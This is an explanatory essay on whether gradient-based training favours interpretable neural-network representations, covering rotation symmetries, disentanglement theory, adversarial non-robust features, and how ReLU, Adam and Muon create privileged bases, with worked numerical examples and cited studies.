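# Does gradient-based training favour interpretable representations, and what does interpretability cost in performance?

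## What it means for training to favour interpretable representations

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers start with random weights and run a training procedure that changes them little by little until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. They often cannot explain how the finished network translates text or classifies photographs, because they did not design the intermediate steps. Interpretability research tries to work out those steps. Two networks can give the same outputs but differ greatly in how hard this is, so it matters which kind ordinary training tends to produce and what a developer gives up by requiring the more interpretable kind.

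### A network and one step of training

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common one, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one hidden unit of such a layer, and its output after the nonlinear function is a number called its activation. The pattern of activations that an input produces is the network's representation of that input. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes and uses, such as "inside a quotation". *The New Associationism* (2026) describes evidence that early layers of image networks encode edges and textures, and later layers encode parts of objects.

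Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the current weights perform on the examples. Gradient descent, the standard method, calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The backpropagation algorithm computes these rates of change for all the weights together.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two neurons and one output. The input is (1, 2) and the correct output is 3. Neuron A has weights 0.5 and 0.25, so its sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, and its activation is 1. Neuron B has weights 1 and −1, so its sum is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output is 2 times A's activation plus 3 times B's, or 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2. The squared-error loss is (2 − 3)² = 1.

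The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (2 − 3) = −2. Multiplying back through the network gives a slope of −2 for the output weight on A, and slopes of −4 and −8 for A's two input weights. B is inactive, so the weights attached to it have slope zero and do not change. With a step size of 0.01, the three weights attached to A become 2.02, 0.54 and 0.33. A's activation rises to 1.20, the output rises to about 2.42, and the loss falls from 1 to about 0.33. The step is calculated to reduce the error in the output, and the calculation does not include whether neuron A stands for anything a person could name. Training a large model repeats this calculation with billions of weights over a vast number of examples.

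### Four senses of "interpretable"

A part of a network is interpretable if a person using specified tools can describe it accurately enough to predict what it does. This definition doesn't specify which part to describe, and researchers use "interpretable" for at least four different properties.

One sense of interpretability concerns whether a single neuron responds to one thing (monosemantic) or to several unrelated things (polysemantic). The label can depend on whether we look at what activates the neuron or at what it contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if we consider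 what activates it, but its contribution to the output is the same in both prompts.

A network can also encode a feature across many neurons, so that a weighted sum of their activations recovers it. The weights define a direction in the space whose axes are the neurons. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". If some weighted sum of the activations at the last word passes a threshold whenever the subject is plural, a researcher can read grammatical number from that direction, regardless of what the individual neurons encode.

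A circuit, a small set of connected parts that carries out a particular behaviour, is also called interpretable if a person can follow it from input to output. Finally, people call a network interpretable when its features match concepts they already have, such as "dog" or "plural". A person may be able to follow a circuit that doesn't use such concepts. For example, Levine describes a small network trained to add whole numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. It learned to turn the numbers into waves and combine them, which amounts to adding positions on a clock face. A mathematician can follow the method, but hardly anyone thinks of it when adding.

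A layer can have readable directions even when its individual neurons are not readable. Suppose a layer of two neurons encodes two features, "inside a quotation" and "in French". The first neuron's activation is 2 for a quotation plus 1 for French, and the second's is 1 for a quotation plus 2 for French. Both neurons are polysemantic, since each responds to both features. Yet two thirds of the first minus one third of the second equals exactly 1 inside a quotation and 0 outside it, whatever the language. The next layer can compute this weighted sum with its own weights.

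The same thing happens in a real network. *Network Dissection* (2017) reports a test on AlexNet, an image classifier, trained to recognise places. The researchers counted how many distinct human-labelled visual concepts lined up with single units in one layer, then applied random rotations to the layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of old ones. The count fell. Rotation preserved every readable direction and the layer's power to tell scenes apart, but many of those directions no longer lined up with single units. In a follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), they retrained the later layers on top of a rotated and an unrotated version, which reached accuracies of 51.7% and 51.9%.

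### How researchers measure it

In human labelling, the most direct measure, a person looks at the inputs that most activate a neuron or direction and tries to name what they have in common. The result depends on how far down the list the person looks. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes a neuron whose strong activations concern the Titanic and whose weak ones include voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Raters will disagree about whether that is one concept or three.

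A stricter test is whether a written description predicts activity the reader has not seen. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and passed the descriptions to another model. That model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It also simulated the neuron's strong activations for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. Random text is an easy contrast, because a description such as "mentions Colorado" will separate the right passages from most others without identifying which word activates the neuron. A description of when a neuron fires can also leave out what the neuron does. For example, the automated description of Shone and Dunlap's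 neuron does not mention John.

Circuit size is the number of parts a behaviour depends on. Smaller circuits are taken to be more interpretable because a person can follow thirty parts more easily than three thousand. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. These are second models trained to rewrite a network's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. But a small circuit may consist of parts that nobody can describe, and a correct account may be longer than it has to be. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), an analysis of how a language model handles line breaks, calls the second problem a "complexity tax". Discrete features described the computation correctly but in many pieces, and a geometric description was simpler. It also matters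 whether size is measured as a share of the network or as a count. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number of them.

Researchers can also check features against factors they already know, either labelled concepts, as in *Network Dissection*, or variables they built into an artificial task. This doesn't require a person to judge each neuron, but it cannot detect a feature that is missing from the list. The clock-face features, for example, would score badly against a list of everyday ideas about numbers. A match may also be only a correlation. Levine explains that to find out whether the network uses a direction, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by replacing that part of the activity with its value from another input and checking whether the behaviour changes. An explanation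 is faithful when it describes what the network actually computes. Matching outputs are not enough to establish this because, as *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) argues, equal predictions do not determine the mechanism.

Any of these scores can make a network look more interpretable than it is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to social emotions in a dead fish. It cites reports that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A high score for a trained network therefore means little without the same test on an untrained network for comparison.

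### Pull, and three separate questions

Many settings of the weights can fit the same data equally well, and training ends at one of them. Call it a pull if training reaches interpretable solutions more often than a random choice among equally good solutions would. In symbols, let S be the set of weight settings whose loss is at most some small value ε, and let I(w) be the score of weights w on a chosen measure of interpretability. Then

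pull = (average of I over training runs) − (average of I over random draws from S).

Suppose 5% of equally good networks have mostly monosemantic neurons. If 60% of training runs end in such a network, training strongly favours them. But if 95% of the equally good networks are of this kind, and 95% of runs end in one, training does not favour them. *Network Dissection* draws nearly the same distinction. Either interpretable concepts lie along most directions, so that any choice of axes would reveal them, or learning converges on special axes. In AlexNet, interpretability drops when the axes are rotated, which supports the second possibility.

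The random draw in the definition needs a sampling rule, and sampling evenly from all the good settings of a large network is not practical. Random rotation is a workable but limited substitute. Rotated copies contain the same features and differ only in how those features line up with the units, so the comparison can show whether training favours readable neurons, but not whether it favours readable directions or human concepts.

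If training favours interpretable representations, it must do so through an inductive bias, which is anything in the architecture, optimiser or training procedure that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A regulariser is a term or constraint that an engineer adds to training to favour a chosen property.

Three questions are easy to run together here:

- Do interpretable solutions have a lower loss? If they do, gradient descent has the same reason to move towards them as towards any better fit.
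- Where the losses are equal, does training end up at interpretable solutions anyway? This is the question of pull.
- Do interpretable networks perform as well on new data, for the same size and computing cost, when someone deliberately builds or trains them to be readable?

The answers differ for AlexNet. Rotating the layer doesn't change how well the network fits the data, so the loss gives no advantage to readable axes, but training produced them anyway. The retrained versions differed by only 0.2 percentage points in accuracy, so performance barely depended on having these axes. These results don't show how making AlexNet more readable than training left it would affect performance.

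### The main positions

The most optimistic position is that ordinary training already produces mostly interpretable parts. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in one open language model have one main function. Researchers disagree about how far that finding extends.

By contrast, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concludes that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". On this account, the interpretable features are directions in activation space that often overlap (known as superposition), and researchers need a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate them.

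Many researchers work from the looser premise that activations encode features, circuits combine those features, and the circuits together carry out algorithms that people can at least partly describe. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out this premise and describes the field as largely qualitative and heavily reliant on human judgement.

Levine holds that current training methods produce AI that its own engineers often cannot understand. Many algorithms fit the data, and engineers cannot tell from training alone which one the model has learned. Levine therefore asks mathematicians for architectures and training methods that learn the same tasks in ways that are easier to understand.

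Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that conventional training makes networks harder to interpret by splitting single concepts into disconnected pieces and tangling unrelated ones together. They compare two small networks that draw the same skull, one evolved by people picking images they liked and the other trained by gradient descent. The evolved network is orderly inside, while the trained one is disjointed. They limit their claim to training a fixed architecture towards a single objective. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes a remedy that keeps gradient descent but adds a loss term rewarding regular, compressible representations.

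## Why the training loss is indifferent to how a network represents things

The main argument against expecting readable networks concerns what the loss measures. It has three premises:

- Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.
- An ordinary loss depends only on the network's outputs and the correct answers.
- Many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs.

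If all three premises hold, a network whose neurons a person can name has the same loss as a scrambled network with identical outputs, so the loss doesn't favour the readable one. Some people go further and conclude that training will almost always produce an unreadable network, because unreadable ones are far more numerous. That conclusion needs another assumption, about how training selects among networks with equal loss, which the premises don't include.

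### Rotating a hidden layer

The claim that many interiors give the same outputs is easiest to prove for a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function. Let x be the input, a list of numbers. A matrix of weights W₁ turns it into the hidden activations h = W₁x, and a second matrix W₂ turns those into the output W₂h = W₂W₁x. Now take any invertible matrix R, which means a transformation that another matrix, R⁻¹, exactly undoes. Replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹. The hidden activations change from h to Rh, but the output is

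(W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)x = W₂(R⁻¹R)W₁x = W₂W₁x.

This holds for every possible input, so no test of accuracy can tell the two networks apart either.

Suppose a network receives an object's colour and size, each coded as a number, and has to output both. In the obvious solution, one hidden unit copies colour and the other copies size, so each layer has two weights of 1 and two of 0. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees makes the first unit 0.71 × colour − 0.71 × size and the second 0.71 × colour + 0.71 × size, where 0.71 stands for 1/√2. The output layer then recovers colour by adding 0.71 times the first unit to 0.71 times the second, and size by subtracting 0.71 times the first from 0.71 times the second.

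| | Separate units | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations for colour 3, size 1 | 3 and 1 | 1.41 and 2.83 |
| Outputs | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Sum of squared weights in each layer | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute weights in each layer | 2 | about 2.83 |

Both rotated units respond to both properties, yet the outputs and the loss are unchanged. Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, but the rotation doesn't change that sum either, so weight decay doesn't favour units that each respond to one property. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights does favour them, because the rotated version spreads the same sum of squares over more nonzero weights, which makes that sum larger.

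The freedom extends well beyond rotation. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived formulas for every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network. In one demonstration the network had to place items in a hierarchy, and they chose weights for which the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. The outputs were still optimal. They then trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted class of every training image the same. (Keeping the predicted classes is a looser requirement than keeping the exact outputs.)

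Requiring the smallest possible sum of squared weights removes most of this freedom in the linear network, but leaves rotations and reflections. Braun and colleagues show that the similarity between the network's internal representations of any two inputs is the same in all of these smallest-weight solutions. What each neuron encodes can still differ completely from one solution to another.

### Why data alone cannot identify the factors

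Colour and size vary independently in the world, but a network can't tell which version is right just by looking for independent quantities in the data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves this for unsupervised learning, in which the training data carry no labels for factors of variation such as colour and size. A representation is disentangled if each number in it tracks a single factor.

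The theorem applies to data that come from two or more independent factors z₁, …, z_d, with joint density p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). Infinitely many invertible functions f then give f(z) the same distribution as z while making every component of f(z) depend on every component of z. Formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere for all i and j.

If two independent factors follow the same bell curve, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two mixtures that are also independent and follow bell curves. The same method works for factors with other distributions if each is stretched onto a bell curve before the rotation and stretched back afterwards. The mixtures f(z) could generate any images that the original factors z could. A representation that separates the factors in one set therefore mixes those in the other, and a learner that sees only the images can't tell which set is real.

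The theorem shows that no method can work for arbitrary data without an inductive bias. Particular architectures and real images might still provide a suitable bias, and Locatello and colleagues tested whether they do by training more than 12,000 models. They combined six methods that add a term to the loss to encourage disentanglement, six strengths for each term, seven data sets of simple images and 50 random seeds, and used the same architecture and optimiser throughout.

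On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A setting chosen for its high score did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials on the same data set and measure, but in only 59.3% when the data set changed. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. These were small models of artificial images, and training on labels or text gives a network more information. Still, the random seed had a large effect even when the loss contained a term intended to separate the factors.

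### Predictive features that people cannot use

Rotation can give a readable and an unreadable network the same loss, but sometimes the unreadable network has the lower loss. The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations change patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. Many researchers had previously regarded these errors as flaws in the network.

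Their definitions use a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f(x) of the image, adjusted to have mean zero. It is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, and robust if the average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst permitted small change to each image. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse its correlation with the label. Standard training makes "no distinction" between the two kinds, since the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

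To test whether such features exist, they took training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a target class for each image, altered the image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

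The new classifier got 63.3% right when Ilyas and colleagues had chosen the target classes at random. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. They acknowledge that some information from visible features can leak into the random version. In a second version, they always gave each true class the same wrong label, so relying on what people see would have led the classifier to the wrong answer. It still got 43.7% right. The imperceptible patterns must therefore carry information about the classes.

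Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They argued that training would have to explicitly encode human priors to produce models that are robust and interpretable.

Later work has complicated the claim that people can't understand these features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposed that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned how useful they are, reasoning that a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone if they were as useful as natural features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which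 exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

Other researchers look for the cause of adversarial examples in superposition, where a network encodes more features than it has dimensions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed their robustness. Training on adversarial examples, in turn, changed the amount of superposition in both the toy models and the image classifier ResNet18. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this to the 2019 account. On synthetic data where the researchers knew which features were robust, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the non-robust ones, leaving fewer to encode.

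So the 2019 result still shows that an ordinary loss can favour patterns people don't see, but it is weaker evidence that people couldn't describe them.

### One picture, two networks

Kumar and colleagues could test whether gradient descent finds an orderly solution when one exists and scores just as well, because their evolved skull network was such a solution. Each of their networks takes the coordinates of one pixel and outputs its colour. Running a network on every pixel draws the picture, and plotting a hidden neuron's activation at each pixel shows that neuron's complete behaviour as an image.

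They rewrote the evolved network as a standard layered network that performs the same computation. Then they replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. The orderly solution was therefore one of the weight settings that training could have reached.

The trained network produced the same image as the evolved one but was organised differently inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has no symmetric pattern until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network might widen the mouth or close one eye, whereas in the trained network it distorted the whole picture. The results were similar for a butterfly and an apple, and with standard ReLU neurons.

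A rotation can hide order, so the researchers also looked for it along other axes. The trained skull network looked slightly more organised along the directions in which its activity varied most, but still much less organised than the evolved one. They also changed the weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. This produced meaningful variations in the evolved network's output and distortions in the trained network's. Rotation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the disorder.

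Kumar and colleagues suspect that training duplicates and tangles concepts, which they call the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They attribute this to the order in which features are discovered. The skull's evolutionary ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like skulls, so later changes built on the symmetry, while gradient descent optimised directly for the final image. But gradient descent may not be the cause. In earlier work they cite, the same evolutionary algorithm, aimed at a fixed target image, produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals.

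This comparison is limited evidence about training in general. Each network learned one image, with every pixel in the training set, so none was tested on new data. The evolved networks are also rare finds from a long search guided by human taste, so the trained networks could be messier than these without being messier than a typical network with equal loss. A comparison with typical networks is needed to measure whether training pushes networks towards or away from messy representations. The evidence for language models is more indirect. The paper reports that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, and that GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Such inconsistency could come from duplicated internal machinery, but it may also have other causes.

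Two replies report that gradient descent can do better on the same kind of task. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds solutions built from reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of network depth and connectivity.

*Are UFOs Real?* instead drops the premise that the loss depends only on outputs. A second network tries to compress each hidden neuron's activity pattern, in one version down to two numbers, and then to rebuild it. The main network's loss becomes

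total loss = task loss + λ × rebuilding error,

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. Trained this way, a network drew the butterfly almost exactly as before, with hidden patterns that followed its symmetry much better. The researchers judged this by eye, but they also measured an effect on a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learning division modulo 97. With the extra term and weight decay, the median run solved unseen problems after about a twelfth of the training steps that weight decay alone required. Gradient descent can evidently reach more orderly solutions when the loss includes a reason to.

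### Equal loss does not mean a random choice

The forum post *The optimizer won’t just guess your intended semantics* gives the counting version of the indifference argument. In its example, a designer who wants a readable model of the world fixes the laws of a quantum chemistry simulator and lets an algorithm search only for a starting state that predicts the observations. The designer hopes the state will describe real atoms, so that someone could look for diamonds in it. But the search could instead find a state containing a simulated computer that works out the predictions by some other method. According to the post, this kind of result is likely because states that use the simulator as intended seem few compared with those that don't.

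Counting solutions can predict which kind training will find only if training picks them roughly in proportion to how many there are. Gradient descent doesn't have to. Take two weights, a and b, with the loss (a + b − 2)². Infinitely many pairs have zero loss, including (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3), because any pair that adds up to 2 will do. If training starts from (0, 0), the slope is the same for both weights, so they grow together and always end at (1, 1). The starting point and the update rule determine which solution training reaches. That solution isn't obviously the easiest to interpret, since (2, 0) uses only one weight.

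The loss depends only on a network's outputs, but its gradient also depends on the weights, so two networks that give the same output for every input can change differently during training. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same outputs and the same loss. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so one small gradient step changes the output by an amount proportional to w₁² + w₂². This sum is 2 for the first network and 100.01 for the second, so a step from the same error changes the second network's output about fifty times as much.

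Rotations of a linear hidden layer are an exception. Under plain gradient descent, rotating the starting weights rotates every later step, and therefore the end point, by the same amount. If the starting weights are drawn independently from one bell curve centred on zero, as is common, every rotation of them is equally likely, so training is equally likely to end at any rotation of the solution. The random-choice assumption is correct here, and training does not favour readable neurons. AlexNet matched fewer human concepts after rotation, so something in it must break the symmetry. The nonlinear function applied to each neuron is an obvious candidate.

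Training can also favour interpretable directions, whether or not individual neurons are interpretable. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes. Each token combined one output from every process, and nothing in the data marked the separate parts. Tracking all the combinations jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10.

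The activity shrank to about 10 dimensions during training, with a separate set of directions for each process. Wider networks, which had room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results. Shai and colleagues then made the processes depend on one another, so that tracking them separately made the predictions less accurate. The transformers still learned to track them separately first and added dimensions later. This is hard to explain as a random choice among good solutions, because separate tracking predicted less well. However, the researchers had designed the processes themselves and knew which five parts to look for.

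Noise may also favour some representations over others. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noisy inputs restricts the hidden representation much, but resistance to noise in the weights does. The hidden activity multiplies any error in the second layer's weights, and the second layer's weights multiply any error in the first layer's, so the most resistant solutions keep both the hidden activity and the second layer's weights small. In these solutions, the training data fully determine how similar any two inputs look inside the network. The result doesn't depend on a learning algorithm, so it leaves open whether ordinary training selects for this kind of robustness. Even if it does, the hidden representation can still be rotated, so individual neurons need not be readable.

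### Whether a layer's reader is like a human reader

Another reply to the indifference argument is that each layer has to use the previous layer's output, and can do so only by taking weighted sums and applying a simple function to them. If information is too scrambled for this, the next layer can't use it. On this view, the need to pass information along keeps representations fairly accessible, even though the loss doesn't measure accessibility.

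The constraint is strongest at the end of the network. If the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, everything the output needs must lie along linearly readable directions in that layer. Earlier layers have more freedom because later layers can still decode their representations over several steps.

But training adjusts the next layer together with the layer it reads, so if the first layer's code changes by R, the next can compensate with R⁻¹. The layer after the elephant-shaped one can therefore still read it perfectly. A decoder that can't adjust fails. Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to one hidden layer, then kept it fixed while they moved the network through a series of solutions with identical outputs. The decoder's performance quickly fell, while the network's own output layer kept giving the right answers. When many later layers read the same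 code, such changes are harder to coordinate but still possible, since every later layer can apply the same R⁻¹.

A layer can also combine thousands of activations at once with exact weights, which people can't do, and the combination doesn't need a name or a short description. Ilyas and colleagues found that image classifiers use patterns in photographs that people overlook. Different architectures learned similar patterns, and the researchers use this to explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

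If the next layer can recover a feature with a weighted sum, a researcher who has labelled examples of that feature can usually find a similar sum. This doesn't work for features that nobody has thought of, because they have no labels. Because each layer must use what earlier layers compute, there is some reason to expect readable directions, particularly near the network's output, but little reason to expect single-purpose neurons or familiar concepts.

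## How architecture and optimiser tie features to individual neurons

Since rotation made AlexNet's units less readable, something in the network or its training must treat the neurons' axes differently from other directions. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. A nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately can create one, and so can an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. Both are ordinary parts of training.

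### Why ReLU breaks the rotation argument

Suppose a layer's two weighted sums are 1 and 2. Rotating them by 45 degrees, as in the colour and size example, gives 0.71 × 1 − 0.71 × 2 = −0.71 and 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 2 = 2.12. The result now depends on whether the rotation comes before or after the ReLU:

- ReLU, then rotation: (1, 2) → (1, 2) → (−0.71, 2.12)
- Rotation, then ReLU: (1, 2) → (−0.71, 2.12) → (0, 2.12)

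In a linear network, the next layer could cancel the rotation by applying its inverse. Here the inverse turns (0, 2.12) into (1.5, 1.5) instead of (1, 2). No other matrix can recover the original activations for every input, because the sums (1, 2) and (1.5, 1.5) both become (0, 2.12) after the rotation and the ReLU. Later layers therefore can't tell these two cases apart, even though the original layer gives them different activations.

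Some changes are still harmless. Two neurons can swap places if the next layer's weights swap too. Doubling a neuron's weighted sum doubles its activation, and the next layer can halve the corresponding weight. Flipping the sign doesn't work, because the ReLU then removes the values it used to keep. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out the full list. They looked for every invertible matrix A that has a matching matrix B with

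ReLU(Ax) = B × ReLU(x) for all x.

The only solutions are transformations that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. They also proved that if all these transformations map a finite set of directions onto itself, those directions must lie along the neurons' axes. The ReLU therefore singles out those axes whatever the weights are.

If the activation function explains why AlexNet's axes are readable, rotating a layer without one should not make its axes less readable. Godfrey and colleagues tested this with Network Dissection's measure, which counts the units that match human concepts. Rotating a layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 reduced that count. Rotation did not reduce it in a ResNet-50 with no activation function at that point, or in ConvNeXt, another classifier that lacks one there.

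*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) provides more direct evidence by moving the special axes. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. Their activation functions applied tanh, which smoothly squashes numbers into the range −1 to 1, along directions Bird chose instead of along the neurons' axes. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions, not around the neurons' axes. Bird used gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation, to keep other parts of training from favouring particular axes.

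In a follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird compared ordinary tanh with a version that shortens the whole list of activations without changing its direction:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) × x/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x.

Ordinary tanh and a version that treats all directions alike agree along the neurons' axes. Ordinary tanh tended to produce tight clusters of activations arranged around those axes, while the other version left the activations mostly spread out. The image models were small, but the comparison changed only the activation function, so it is good evidence that the function causes the alignment.

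### Large coordinates in the residual stream

A transformer has a privileged basis in some places and should not have one in others. Every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token. Blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) read the stream through one weight matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each of their neurons, and write back through another matrix. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, the neurons form a privileged basis. The stream should not have one, because one could rotate it and cancel the rotation in every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. The main exception is normalisation, which rescales the stream, often with a separate learned scale for each coordinate.

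A few coordinates of the residual stream in large language models take values up to 20 times larger than any others. This is surprising because a feature pointing in a random direction among d coordinates would contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of these outliers among its 1,280 coordinates.

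They measured the effect with kurtosis, the average of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴ over the coordinates, where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Features pointing in random directions should give a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a normal distribution, and a few very large coordinates raise it. Many papers subtract 3 and report "excess kurtosis". The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation.

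Elhage and colleagues found that the outliers were at least as extreme when the normalisation used one shared scale, which ruled out separate scales as the cause. Rounding errors were also unlikely to be the cause, because rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss. They then trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, but the outliers now appeared in the coordinates the layers used for their calculations, and not in the stream. By elimination, they provisionally attributed the outliers to the optimiser, Adam.

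### How Adam depends on the axes

Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradient:

step = −η × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, η is the step size and ε is a small constant. On the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about η, however large its gradient is.

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Adam's first step is −η × (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies along one axis, it becomes (5, 0), and Adam's first step is −η × (1, 0), which is −η × (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Plain gradient descent moves in the direction of −(3, 4) either way. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, even when rotating them leaves the loss unchanged.

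Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, ran the test that Elhage and colleagues had left open. They trained the same 12-million-parameter language model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent and momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 without it. The run without Adam needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which helps explain why developers still use Adam. Caples and Neuhaus did not determine exactly how Adam's scaling produces a few very large coordinates.

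The dependence on axes also appears in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens to use. A head compares tokens using two matrices, and rotating both together leaves its output unchanged. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers that initially differed only by such a rotation. After one step of Adam, their outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair separated by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the products of the two matrices, which the rotation leaves unchanged, differed by 56%. Adam's separate scaling of each weight caused this divergence, since the rotated pairs differed no more than the controls under plain gradient descent or a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all weights.

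### Whether Muon removes the effect

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats a weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains the amount of stretching along each. Muon takes a running average of the gradient, keeps its U and V, and sets every nonzero stretch to 1, so the update is UVᵀ. Rotating the weights therefore rotates the update in the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the current models trained with Muon.

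Much of the evidence about Muon's effect on outliers comes from research on compression, because a few huge values cause large rounding errors when engineers store a model's numbers in 4 bits. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Their usual Muon setup still used Adam for the embeddings, the table that gives each token its initial list of numbers. They also tried two changes to the architecture, giving each normalisation layer a single scale and adding a matrix that mixes the embeddings' coordinates.

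| Optimiser and architecture | Excess kurtosis | Average benchmark score before compression |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575.12 | 41.5 |
| Muon for all weights | 361.35 | 41.0 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings, and single-scale normalisation | 66.69 | 41.8 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings, and mixed embeddings | 703.23 | 40.0 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings, and both changes | 0.04 | 41.4 |

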